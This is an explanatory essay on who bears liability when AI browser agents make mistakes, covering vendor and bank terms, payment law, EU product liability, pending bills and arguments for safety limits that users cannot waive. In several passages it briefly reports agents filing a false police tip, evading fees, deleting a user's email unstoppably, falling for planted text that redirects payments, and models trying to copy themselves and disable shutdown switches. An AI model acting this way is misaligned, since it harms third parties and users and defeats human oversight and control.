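Google tells users of its browser agent that they are responsible for unexpected purchases. This notice becomes a contract term only if the user accepts it or the contract incorporates it. Otherwise it is a warning, which could still count against a user who ignored it. Anthropic's terms refer to guidelines that the company posts on its services, so it could argue that some of its help pages are part of the contract.

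Business customers usually get harsher standard terms, though a large firm may be able to negotiate. Barry's *AI Terms of Service Hope You Don't Read the Fine Print* reports that the major providers of AI to businesses disclaim accuracy, exclude consequential losses and typically cap damages at the last 12 months' fees. OpenAI supplies its services "as is". Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026) explains how these terms apply when software takes actions instead of producing text. If a supplier says customers shouldn't rely on its software's outputs, and one of those outputs is a payment to the wrong company, the customer bears the loss.

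Caps on a vendor's liability can be small next to the possible losses. Mayer Brown's *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a company that tells its agent to buy 10 chairs at $100 each. The agent gets stuck in a loop and buys one chair 1,000 times, so the company spends $100,000 instead of $1,000. If the company paid the agent's vendor $200 a month, a cap of 12 months' fees would limit its claim to $2,400. Mayer Brown suggests that the company might argue gross negligence to recover more than the cap.

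In Britain, a supplier of business software must by default use reasonable care and skill, according to Mondaq's *Spotlight On Agentic AI*. The supplier can meet that standard even if the agent makes mistakes, because the duty concerns how the supplier built it. Contracts often replace the duty with a promise to follow "good industry practice", which is hard to define while the industry is new.

Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes the updated commercial terms of an unnamed company, "one of the biggest builders" of AI agents, which hold a business customer "solely responsible" if the AI makes a mistake. The law firm quotes only those two words from the clause, so readers can't tell whether it has exceptions, such as for faults the vendor knew about. The company's consumer terms may differ.

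### People who never clicked

Suppose the traveller's agent forwards a friend's medical details while clearing out her mail. The friend never accepted the vendor's terms, so the vendor can't use them to block a claim. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II*, the injured person could argue that the vendor designed the agent defectively, for example by not requiring human approval for high-stakes actions, or failed to warn people of the danger. The friend might also sue the traveller, who chose to give the agent access to her mail.

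A contract can still influence who finally pays. ConductAtlas recorded a clause in Anthropic's commercial terms of May 2026 that requires the customer to indemnify Anthropic, meaning to cover certain claims others bring against the company. The injured person can still sue Anthropic, which may then ask the customer for the money. The indemnity is worth very little if the customer has gone bankrupt, which is one reason it can't replace the vendor's own care.

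The same principle can work against a shop or website. A customer who signs up with an online shop may agree not to use automated tools there, but the company that makes her agent has not. Balogun Harold points out that the shop therefore can't rely on a contract to recover losses from that company. Amazon has nevertheless sued Perplexity over its shopping agent.

Lawyers often cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) in discussions of agents. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It wrongly told him he could claim the discount after buying his ticket. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own answers, and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

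The tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot told Moffatt, a customer. Moffatt hadn't chosen the chatbot, set it up or given it a task, so the tribunal didn't decide whether users are responsible for agents they run through someone else's product. A user could cite the decision against a vendor that blamed its own software.

### A ticket for the wrong month

Suppose the traveller asks for a flight on 11 May, but her agent buys a non-refundable $900 ticket for 11 June. The airline's website shows a summary with a "Confirm" button, and the agent clicks it. No person looks at the booking.

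She and the airline almost certainly have a contract. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), "electronic agents", meaning automated programs that act without human review, can form a contract even if nobody knew about the individual transaction. The law firm Proskauer notes that the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted the Act. The federal E-SIGN Act also accepts such contracts, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

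Under UETA, an individual can also cancel the result of an error she made while dealing with another person's electronic agent, if the agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must notify the other side promptly, return or destroy what she received as instructed, and not have benefited from it. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) stresses that companies can't remove this right by contract, even with a clause that makes the customer responsible for all of an agent's mistakes.

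But the right may not help the traveller. The airline's page offered a chance to correct the date, though only her agent saw it. The error also has to be her own, and here the agent misread the month. If she had typed "June" by mistake, she could argue that she made an error while dealing with the vendor's program, but the vendor didn't sell the ticket. The drafters finished the Act in 1999 and had in mind a person mistyping on a shop's website. No American court appears to have decided how the rule applies when the buyer's own software makes the mistake.

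She could fall back on the ordinary law of mistake, which helps most when the other side had reason to know something was wrong. An airline has no reason to question a ticket for June, but a shop might have reason to question 1,000 separate orders for one chair from the same customer in an afternoon.

Her bank might also refund her. If she paid by debit card, Regulation E limits her loss from unauthorized transfers. The limit is $50 if she reports a lost or stolen card or password within two business days of learning about it, and usually $500 if she reports later. She can lose more if she ignores her statements for over 60 days. But a transfer generally counts as authorized if she gave her card or password to the person who made it, unless she has told the bank that this person may no longer use it. The official commentary applies this rule to a relative or colleague who spends more than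 the cardholder allowed.

The rule's use of the word "person" probably doesn't help her, even though software isn't a person, because a court could treat the vendor as the person she gave the card to, or the agent as a tool she used to make the payment herself. According to a legal alert on Mondaq, the legal position between users and their banks is largely settled, for AI agents as much as for people.

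Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, protects her somewhat more by capping her loss from unauthorized use at $50. But a charge is authorized if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's own conduct gives a merchant good reason to believe that someone may use her card. In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a company had let a man use its card to buy fuel for some flights, and he also used it for others. The Second Circuit held that the company had to pay for the extra fuel.

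A credit card user can also dispute a charge for goods or services that she didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. According to Mondaq, this makes it easier for her to get out of an agent's purchase, usually at the merchant's expense. The traveller would still have a fairly weak case, because the airline is ready to provide the flight her agent ordered.

The table compares her ticket with three other ways to lose money. The answers come from rules written for people who misuse cards, so even the more certain ones are predictions about how those rules would apply to agents.

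| What happened | Debit card or bank transfer (Regulation E) | Credit card (Regulation Z) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent buys a ticket for the wrong month | Authorized, because she gave it her card | Probably authorized, though she can try to dispute the charge |
| She tells the bank to stop accepting the agent's payments, but it buys another ticket | Unauthorized once the bank has had notice | Unclear, because the airline may still reasonably think that the agent acts for her |
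| Planted text makes the agent pay a thief | Undecided | Undecided |
| A thief steals her details from the agent's vendor and uses them himself | Probably unauthorized | Unauthorized |

The hardest case is a payment caused by text that a thief planted for the agent to read. The user can argue that the thief caused the payment without her authority and that she got nothing for it. Her bank can reply that she gave the agent her card, and that an agent fooled by a stranger is like a relative who spends too much. The user's argument seems better, because a relative chooses to overspend, while here a criminal chooses where the money goes. But the bank sees an ordinary payment in both cases and cannot tell which one it is dealing with.

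Businesses have less protection. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a bank and a business can agree on a security procedure. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the business is generally responsible for a payment even if nobody authorized it.

### What the banks changed in late 2026

Several large American banks rewrote their terms after Meta launched Muse, a personal assistant that can log in to other companies' sites. According to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*, JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup block outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts. Under JPMorgan's new agreement, which applies from January 2027, a customer who still gives an agent access authorizes everything it does.

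Citi told reporters that customers who give outside agents access "are responsible for activities conducted through those agents", as TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports. Citi's own AI tools are exempt. The Swedish business site Realtid adds in *Bankerna* that Citi's customers bear the loss even if the outside tool leaks their passwords or someone hacks it.

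Wells Fargo allows outside agents at the customer's own risk. Its summary for customers cautiously states that requests made through an AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". According to National Law Review, the section it summarizes is firmer, deeming all such transactions authorized and disclaiming any duty to monitor them. The bank already treated human helpers in much the same way in the May version of its *Online Access Agreement* (2026), under which customers had authorized whatever a person they appointed did with the account, including transactions the customer "did not want or intend".

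That older clause made customers solely responsible "unless prohibited by applicable law". The exception matters because a bank can't use its terms to give a consumer less protection than the Electronic Fund Transfer Act does. If a thief steals a Citi customer's password from an AI company and empties her account, Regulation E probably treats the transfers as unauthorized, regardless of the user agreement. In the case of the wrong ticket, the new terms mostly repeat what the regulation already implies.

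Wells Fargo's most unusual demand, reported by Realtid, is that customers must withdraw an agent's permission in time, keep proof that they did so, and show it to the bank on request. A consultant at Wolters Kluwer asks what happens if a customer can prove she told the agent to stop but it carries on. For consumer accounts, the Act requires the bank to prove that a disputed transfer was authorized, so a customer who has told her bank that the agent may no longer act shouldn't lose the dispute only because she can't produce a record from the agent's vendor.

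Shops have begun to adopt similar terms. Target now treats purchases by AI agents as authorized by the customer, according to Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026). Those terms may help Target in a refund dispute, but they can't bind the customer's card issuer on whether Regulation Z protects her.

### When the user blames the vendor

The law is least clear when a user brings a claim against the company that provides the agent. Mondaq found no statute that decides what happens when an agent exceeds its user's instructions, so the outcome depends on the contract and on how a court interprets the facts. Its example is an agent that books a flight with a one-hour connection, during which the passenger has to clear customs and recheck her bags. The ticket meets every condition she typed, but she could reasonably argue that her instructions implied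 enough time to make the connection.

Such cases may take a long time to produce clear rules. A $900 loss is too small for most people to sue over, and contracts often keep disputes out of court. Wells Fargo's agreement, for instance, sends most disputes to arbitration and waives class actions. Arbitrators' decisions are often private and don't bind later courts, so one user's win may not help the next person with the same complaint.

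Who wins a dispute will often depend on the records. Visa requires companies that offer payments by AI agents to verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it, and keep details of each transaction. A company that follows these rules can probably avoid fines from Visa, but its customers can still sue it for going beyond what they asked. The traveller would have a much better claim if she could show that she typed "May", but the vendor may hold the only complete record of what she typed.

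## Safety limits that a user cannot waive

A safety floor is a minimum protection that a user cannot waive by agreement or switch off. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act is an example, since the traveller's bank can't use its terms to override the Act. A vendor can also build a floor into its product by leaving out the setting that would remove a protection. In both cases, someone else has decided that the user's consent isn't enough to remove the protection, and that decision needs a justification.

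### The case for letting users decide

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, not for her own good. He thought that she cares most about how her life goes and knows far more about it than anyone else, while officials rely on general assumptions that may be wrong or may not fit her case. In *Harm to Self* (1986), the philosopher Joel Feinberg put more weight on her right to run her own life. On his view, a competent person may freely take a foolish risk even if stopping her would make her better off.

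Users differ in skill, and a rule written for beginners can burden everyone else. Suppose a system administrator has an agent delete 2,000 expired test databases a month. If the agent had to ask before each deletion and she took ten seconds to answer, she would spend about five and a half hours a month answering. She keeps backups and knows what can go wrong, so she would gain almost nothing from being asked.

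Users also differ in how much they need an agent's help. Anthropic's block on purchases in Claude in Chrome is a small nuisance to someone who can click "buy" herself, but someone who finds a mouse painful to use loses the help she most wanted.

People routinely delegate serious matters, such as when they let an accountant file their taxes or give a friend their house keys. Most would be insulted by a law that banned this because they might trust the wrong person. Strict limits can also backfire, because an expert who finds a product too restrictive can install an open-source agent and set it up with no limits.

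Even poor consent may be worth keeping. *Disconsents* (Levinson and Pozen, 2026), a law review article about the failure of consent across American law, reports the argument that online contracts let companies offer different terms and prices to people who want different things. Stricter rules might remove options that some people were happy with.

### Protecting a user who doesn't know the risk

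Mill allowed one kind of interference that looks paternalistic. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. Similarly, a user who turns on "Edit automatically" may not realize that it lets the agent delete her files. If the vendor holds back deletions until she knows, it isn't overriding a decision she has made.

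Feinberg's soft paternalism permits interference in only two cases: when a choice is substantially involuntary, for instance because the person is ignorant of the danger, and when time is needed to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism also overrides informed, voluntary choices, and he rejected it. He thought a choice should have to be more fully voluntary when the risk is greater or the harm harder to undo. By that standard, a casual click is enough to let an agent archive newsletters but not to let it permanently delete all the mail in a mailbox.

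Mill thought that if a man was about to cross a bridge that might be unsafe, others should warn him and then let him decide. Most harms from agents are also only possibilities, so his example supports less interference with the use of agents than it may seem to. But a warning works only if it reaches the person, and disclaimers often don't.

A vendor usually can't tell which users understand a setting, so a ban that protects some users will override the informed choices of others. Suppose 1,000 people want to turn on a mode that deletes files permanently. A hundred understand it and would gain $50 each from using it, while the other 900 don't and would lose $10 each on average. If the vendor offers the mode to everyone, its users lose a net $4,000. If it bans the mode, they neither gain nor lose. If it offers the mode only to people who correctly answer a few questions about what it does,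 and 90 of those who understand it and 45 of those who don't pass, its users gain a net $4,050.

The figures are invented, and the result depends on how well the questions separate informed users from uninformed ones. If anyone can guess the answers, the quiz screens out no one. But when a user risks only her own files, a check like this should be tried before a ban, since it protects uninformed users and still lets informed ones take the risk.

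### Harm to others, and what sellers know

None of this reasoning covers people who never agreed to anything. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic revealed its agents had submitted a false homicide tip in Philadelphia, tried to apply for visas on a State Department website, and evaded a fee for public data on a state site. Even a well-informed user can't accept such risks on behalf of the police or visa officials. Mill's own principle allows society to step in here, but it doesn't require agents to be harmless. Drivers put pedestrians at risk without their consent, and instead of banning cars, the law requires drivers to take care and carry insurance.

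Vendors also know more than users do, because a vendor can study failures across all its customers, while each customer sees only her own. Even a careful user may not be able to compensate for a weak product. Chris Painter, president of METR, told a Senate subcommittee that agents do so much so quickly that people often can't supervise them in detail, as Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*.

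A vendor that can disclaim a loss has less reason to prevent it. Suppose a repair costs a vendor $1 per user and removes a one in 500 chance of a $2,000 loss, an expected loss of $4 per user. A vendor that has to pay for the losses will make the repair, but one that can pass them on to its customers saves $1 per user by skipping it, unless enough customers notice and leave. Senator Josh Hawley guesses that AI companies would give more attention to how they develop their agents if they knew they would be liable, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Reputation already gives vendors some reason to be careful, and liability would probably raise prices, so careful users would partly pay for the losses of careless ones.

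### Clauses that courts refused to enforce

The New Jersey Supreme Court decided *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* in 1960. Claus Henningsen had bought a new Plymouth, and ten days after delivery the steering failed while his wife Helen was driving, and the car hit a wall. Fine print on the back of the order form replaced all other warranties with a promise to replace defective parts for 90 days or 4,000 miles. The court refused to enforce the clause. Almost all American carmakers used the same form, so Henningsen couldn't have got better terms from a competitor. The court also allowed Helen to claim under the warranty, although she had not bought the car or signed anything.

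Someone harmed by an agent could make both arguments, since the large vendors' terms are similar and that person may never have seen them. But Helen Henningsen was physically injured, and American law protects people less against losing money. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a clause that limits damages for personal injury from consumer goods is presumptively unconscionable, while one that limits damages for commercial loss is not.

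Three years later, in *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California*, the California Supreme Court considered a release that a hospital required patients to sign on admission. By signing it, Hugo Tunkl had given up any claim for the negligence of the hospital's staff, as long as the hospital had chosen them carefully. The court held the release invalid and listed features that make such a clause contrary to the public interest. In such cases, the business is suitable for public regulation, provides an important or even necessary service, and serves anyone who qualifies. It has much more bargaining power than its customers, uses a standard contract with no option to pay extra for protection against negligence, and has the customer or her property under its control. A release can be invalid even if only some of these features are present.

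Browser agents have several of the features that California courts weigh against enforcing a release of liability. Vendors offer agents to the public on standard terms, customers can't usually pay more to keep their right to sue, and the agent handles their property. But most people could book their own flights, and California courts have upheld many releases for gyms and sports partly because those services aren't essential. The argument against enforcing a release would be stronger for someone who depends on an agent because of a disability. Even a release for an optional recreational programme generally can't cover gross negligence, as the California Supreme Court held in a 2007 case about a girl who drowned at a city's summer camp.

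### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, goes further than either decision. A company can't exclude or limit its liability under the directive to an injured person, by contract or otherwise. The injured person doesn't have to prove negligence, but she must show that a defect in the product caused her loss. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. Courts may presume the defect or the causal link when the technology makes proof too difficult.

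The directive treats software, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, as a product. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it in the course of business. Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for some losses.

| What a defective agent does | Can its user claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Injures her by moving a machine | Yes, including for medically recognized psychological harm |
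| Permanently deletes her family photos | Yes, unless she can restore them at no cost |
| Permanently deletes mail that she uses for work | No, even if she also uses it privately |
| Buys a $900 ticket for the wrong month | No, because she has lost only money |
| Leaks her private messages | Not for the leak alone, though data protection law may help her |

The strongest rule against waivers may therefore not cover the most common complaints about agents. A European whose agent bought the wrong ticket would have to rely instead on her contract and the law on unfair terms.

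The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. EU countries must write it into national law by that date. An older agent can come under the new rules if an update changes it substantially. Countries may still differ, for example on whether a company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. If a country misses the deadline, a user there generally can't sue a private company under the directive itself, although judges must read existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

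### Laws and bills aimed at agents

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, couldn't have foreseen it, or share the blame with somebody else. The law applies to users as well as vendors, so if the traveller's agent forwards a friend's medical details, she can't defend herself against the friend's claim by saying that the agent acted on its own. But AB 316 doesn't create a new right to compensation or forbid vendors to ask users to give up their claims, so the minimum protection it provides is very limited.

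Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy want to extend the federal law against hacking. That law generally requires an intentional act, Dickinson Wright explains, so it may not cover a company that didn't know its agent had broken into a system. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the AI Agent Accountability Act would make anyone who knowingly runs an agent liable if the agent recklessly causes damage or loss through hacking. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable safeguards. Federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop either of them.

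A user can't waive a criminal prosecution or an attorney general's lawsuit, so these parts of the bill would guarantee a minimum of protection. They would cover hacking, but not a deleted mailbox or a wrong ticket. They could also burden users, since it is hard to judge whether someone who left a vendor's default on was "reckless". Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified at Hawley's hearing, recommended strict liability for developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Strict liability would avoid disputes over what anyone knew.

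Dickinson Wright says the senators announced the bill on 1 October 2026, and *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) says they have introduced it. In November it was still a proposal. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current two-year term ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors may have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, and at least one business group is asking them for AI liability rules (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

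A bill from Senator Mark Warner, S. 5051, applies more directly to ordinary errands. Warner's office (2026) says certain agents acting for users on large platforms would owe those users duties like a trustee's. These agents couldn't act against the user's instructions or reasonable expectations, and would have to show the care of an ordinarily prudent person. FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents* reports that no contract could waive these duties. On that reading, a vendor couldn't avoid a claim over the wrong ticket just by making the customer responsible for all the agent's actions. But Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the bill doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user, so the customer might still owe the airline.

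### Limits that vendors set themselves

Vendors can act faster than legislatures. Since 12 November 2026, under Anthropic's usage policy, anyone who connects Claude to hardware that can act autonomously and could injure people has had to follow the company's Model Hardware Standard and put suitable safeguards in place, according to Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026). The policy also requires oversight by a qualified person when Claude may influence somebody's health, legal rights, finances, livelihood or access to essential services. Both rules can protect people who have never used Claude, such as a worker beside a robot or someone applying for a loan.

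However, a rule in a policy is much weaker than a limit in the product. Claude in Chrome won't make a purchase even if the user wants it to, but a company that ignores the hardware rule may still be able to run its robot normally. Marks & Clerk asks how Anthropic will enforce the policy and whether contract terms are enough. An injured worker might cite the rule as evidence of what a careful company does, but she probably couldn't enforce it herself.

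Vendors can also withdraw their own limits. Krishnan reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal made this objection to the White House's "morally binding" safety pledge, which companies could stop honouring. Anthropic could likewise start allowing purchases in its browser agent next month. That would be reasonable if buyers wanted the feature and it worked well. Dropping a limit that protects outsiders would be more worrying, because they aren't Anthropic's customers and can't take their business elsewhere.

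### When to repair consent and when to replace it

Levinson and Pozen describe four ways to respond when consent works badly. Lawmakers can accept poor consent as valid, as courts do with unread terms. They can try to improve it through better disclosure and limits on pressure, or replace it with mandatory rules. Or they can change the conditions that make it poor, such as a large imbalance of power between the parties. Levinson and Pozen prefer the last approach, and find that better disclosure on its own has usually achieved little.

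Warner's bill would also require platforms with at least 50 million American customers to admit independent agents on fair terms, according to *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026). An Amazon customer could then choose an agent that doesn't belong to Amazon, but she still might not understand what that agent or Amazon's own could do to her files.

Levinson and Pozen argue that the case for relying on consent is weakest where people value it mainly as a means to something else and it consistently fails to deliver that. Using an agent involves more than one kind of consent. Only a traveller can decide that she wants to go to Lisbon, and an agent that books a trip she never asked for isn't acting for her. By contrast, hardly anyone values giving up the right to sue for its own sake. That consent is useful only if it brings her a lower price or a better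 choice of products, so replacing it with a mandatory rule restricts her freedom much less.

They also warn that mandatory rules can sacrifice choice, and that their effects depend heavily on who writes them. A regulator might ban something useful, and a vendor might call a limit "safety" when it mainly keeps customers on its own service. A good candidate for a limit that users cannot waive would therefore restrict competent users very little, and would either protect people who didn't agree to the risk or prevent severe harm where consent is reliably poor. The case of an expert who wants an exception is a useful test of whether the limit restricts competent users too much.

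### Five protections and the experts who object

A ban on irreversible actions fails this test. For example, a therapist may have a legal duty to delete old patient files permanently. The agent could instead refuse irreversible actions unless the user has specifically allowed that kind of action and knows she can't undo it. The therapist could write one rule covering all files in a named folder after their retention date, and never see another prompt. This confirms her consent without overriding it. On Feinberg's view, a user could also accept the risk of an agent controlling a machine that could injure only her, although a vendor can hardly check whether anyone else is in the room.

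Harm to others is a better basis for a fixed limit, because the user has no authority to accept that harm on their behalf. A security tester may want an agent that breaks into computers, but her expertise doesn't entitle her to attack a stranger's. She can attack a system if its owner agrees, because the owner can accept the risk. The vendor should therefore ask for evidence of the owner's permission rather than the tester's skill. Requiring permission in advance would be unreasonable for smaller risks, such as an agent sending someone an unwanted email, and ordinary rules about care and compensation are enough for those.

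Mill's argument against slavery contracts also supports a working stop control. He thought that a contract to sell oneself into slavery should have no force, because the seller gives up the very liberty that justified letting her choose. Giving an agent some authority for an afternoon is nothing like slavery, but if a user could never take that authority back, it would raise a small version of the same problem, because her later refusal should matter as much as her original consent.

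Someone trying to stop gambling might want an agent that keeps blocking betting sites even when she tells it to stop. A vendor could offer this without making the agent impossible to stop. It could let her choose a delay of a day or a week before the block ends, while keeping her power to halt everything else the agent does. A robot arm doesn't need to be impossible to stop either, but cutting its power could make it drop its load, so a stop command should move it to a safe position first.

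The control also has to work when the agent doesn't cooperate. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act that month. The bill would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems at short notice, but Semafor notes that models have already tried to copy themselves and disable such switches. Vendors should be able to cut off an agent's access to a user's accounts from outside the model. Summer Yue needed a control like that when her agent was deleting her email and she couldn't stop it from her phone.

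Experts reasonably object to compulsory records because a log of everything an agent reads could leak. A journalist may be safer if no record of her sources exists. Warner's proposal would require real-time records but let users tell the agent to delete them. That respects the journalist's privacy, but it would also let a user whose agent had harmed a stranger destroy the evidence. A narrower requirement that users could not waive would keep records of what the agent did to the outside world, such as payments and changes to other people's systems, but not of what it read. These records would be kept for as long as somebody could bring a claim. The journalist's messages to sources would need an exception, because even a list of recipients could expose the sources.

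Of these protections, compensation is the one that experts may most reasonably want to give up for a lower price. A large company with its own insurance could prefer a cheaper agent and accept the losses itself, and the EU directive lets businesses do this. For consumers, *Tunkl* suggests a compromise in which the vendor offers the same product at two prices, with the higher price including cover for the vendor's negligence. Some consumers would choose well, but many would probably take the lower price without knowing what they had given up.

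A rule could let consumers waive claims for small financial losses in return for a clearly stated discount, but not claims for injury, gross negligence or dangers the vendor knew about and hid. No user, however expert, could waive a stranger's claim. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) reports that a House Democrat's draft of October 2026 would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. A right to sue may be worth little if the vendor or user can't pay, so guaranteeing minimum compensation might also require compulsory insurance, as it does for drivers.

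Most other settings are better left to users. They can decide which mailbox to connect, how much the agent may spend, whether it asks before each step, and how much risk of a badly chosen flight they will accept to save an evening's work. An expert and a beginner will often choose differently, and both can be right.
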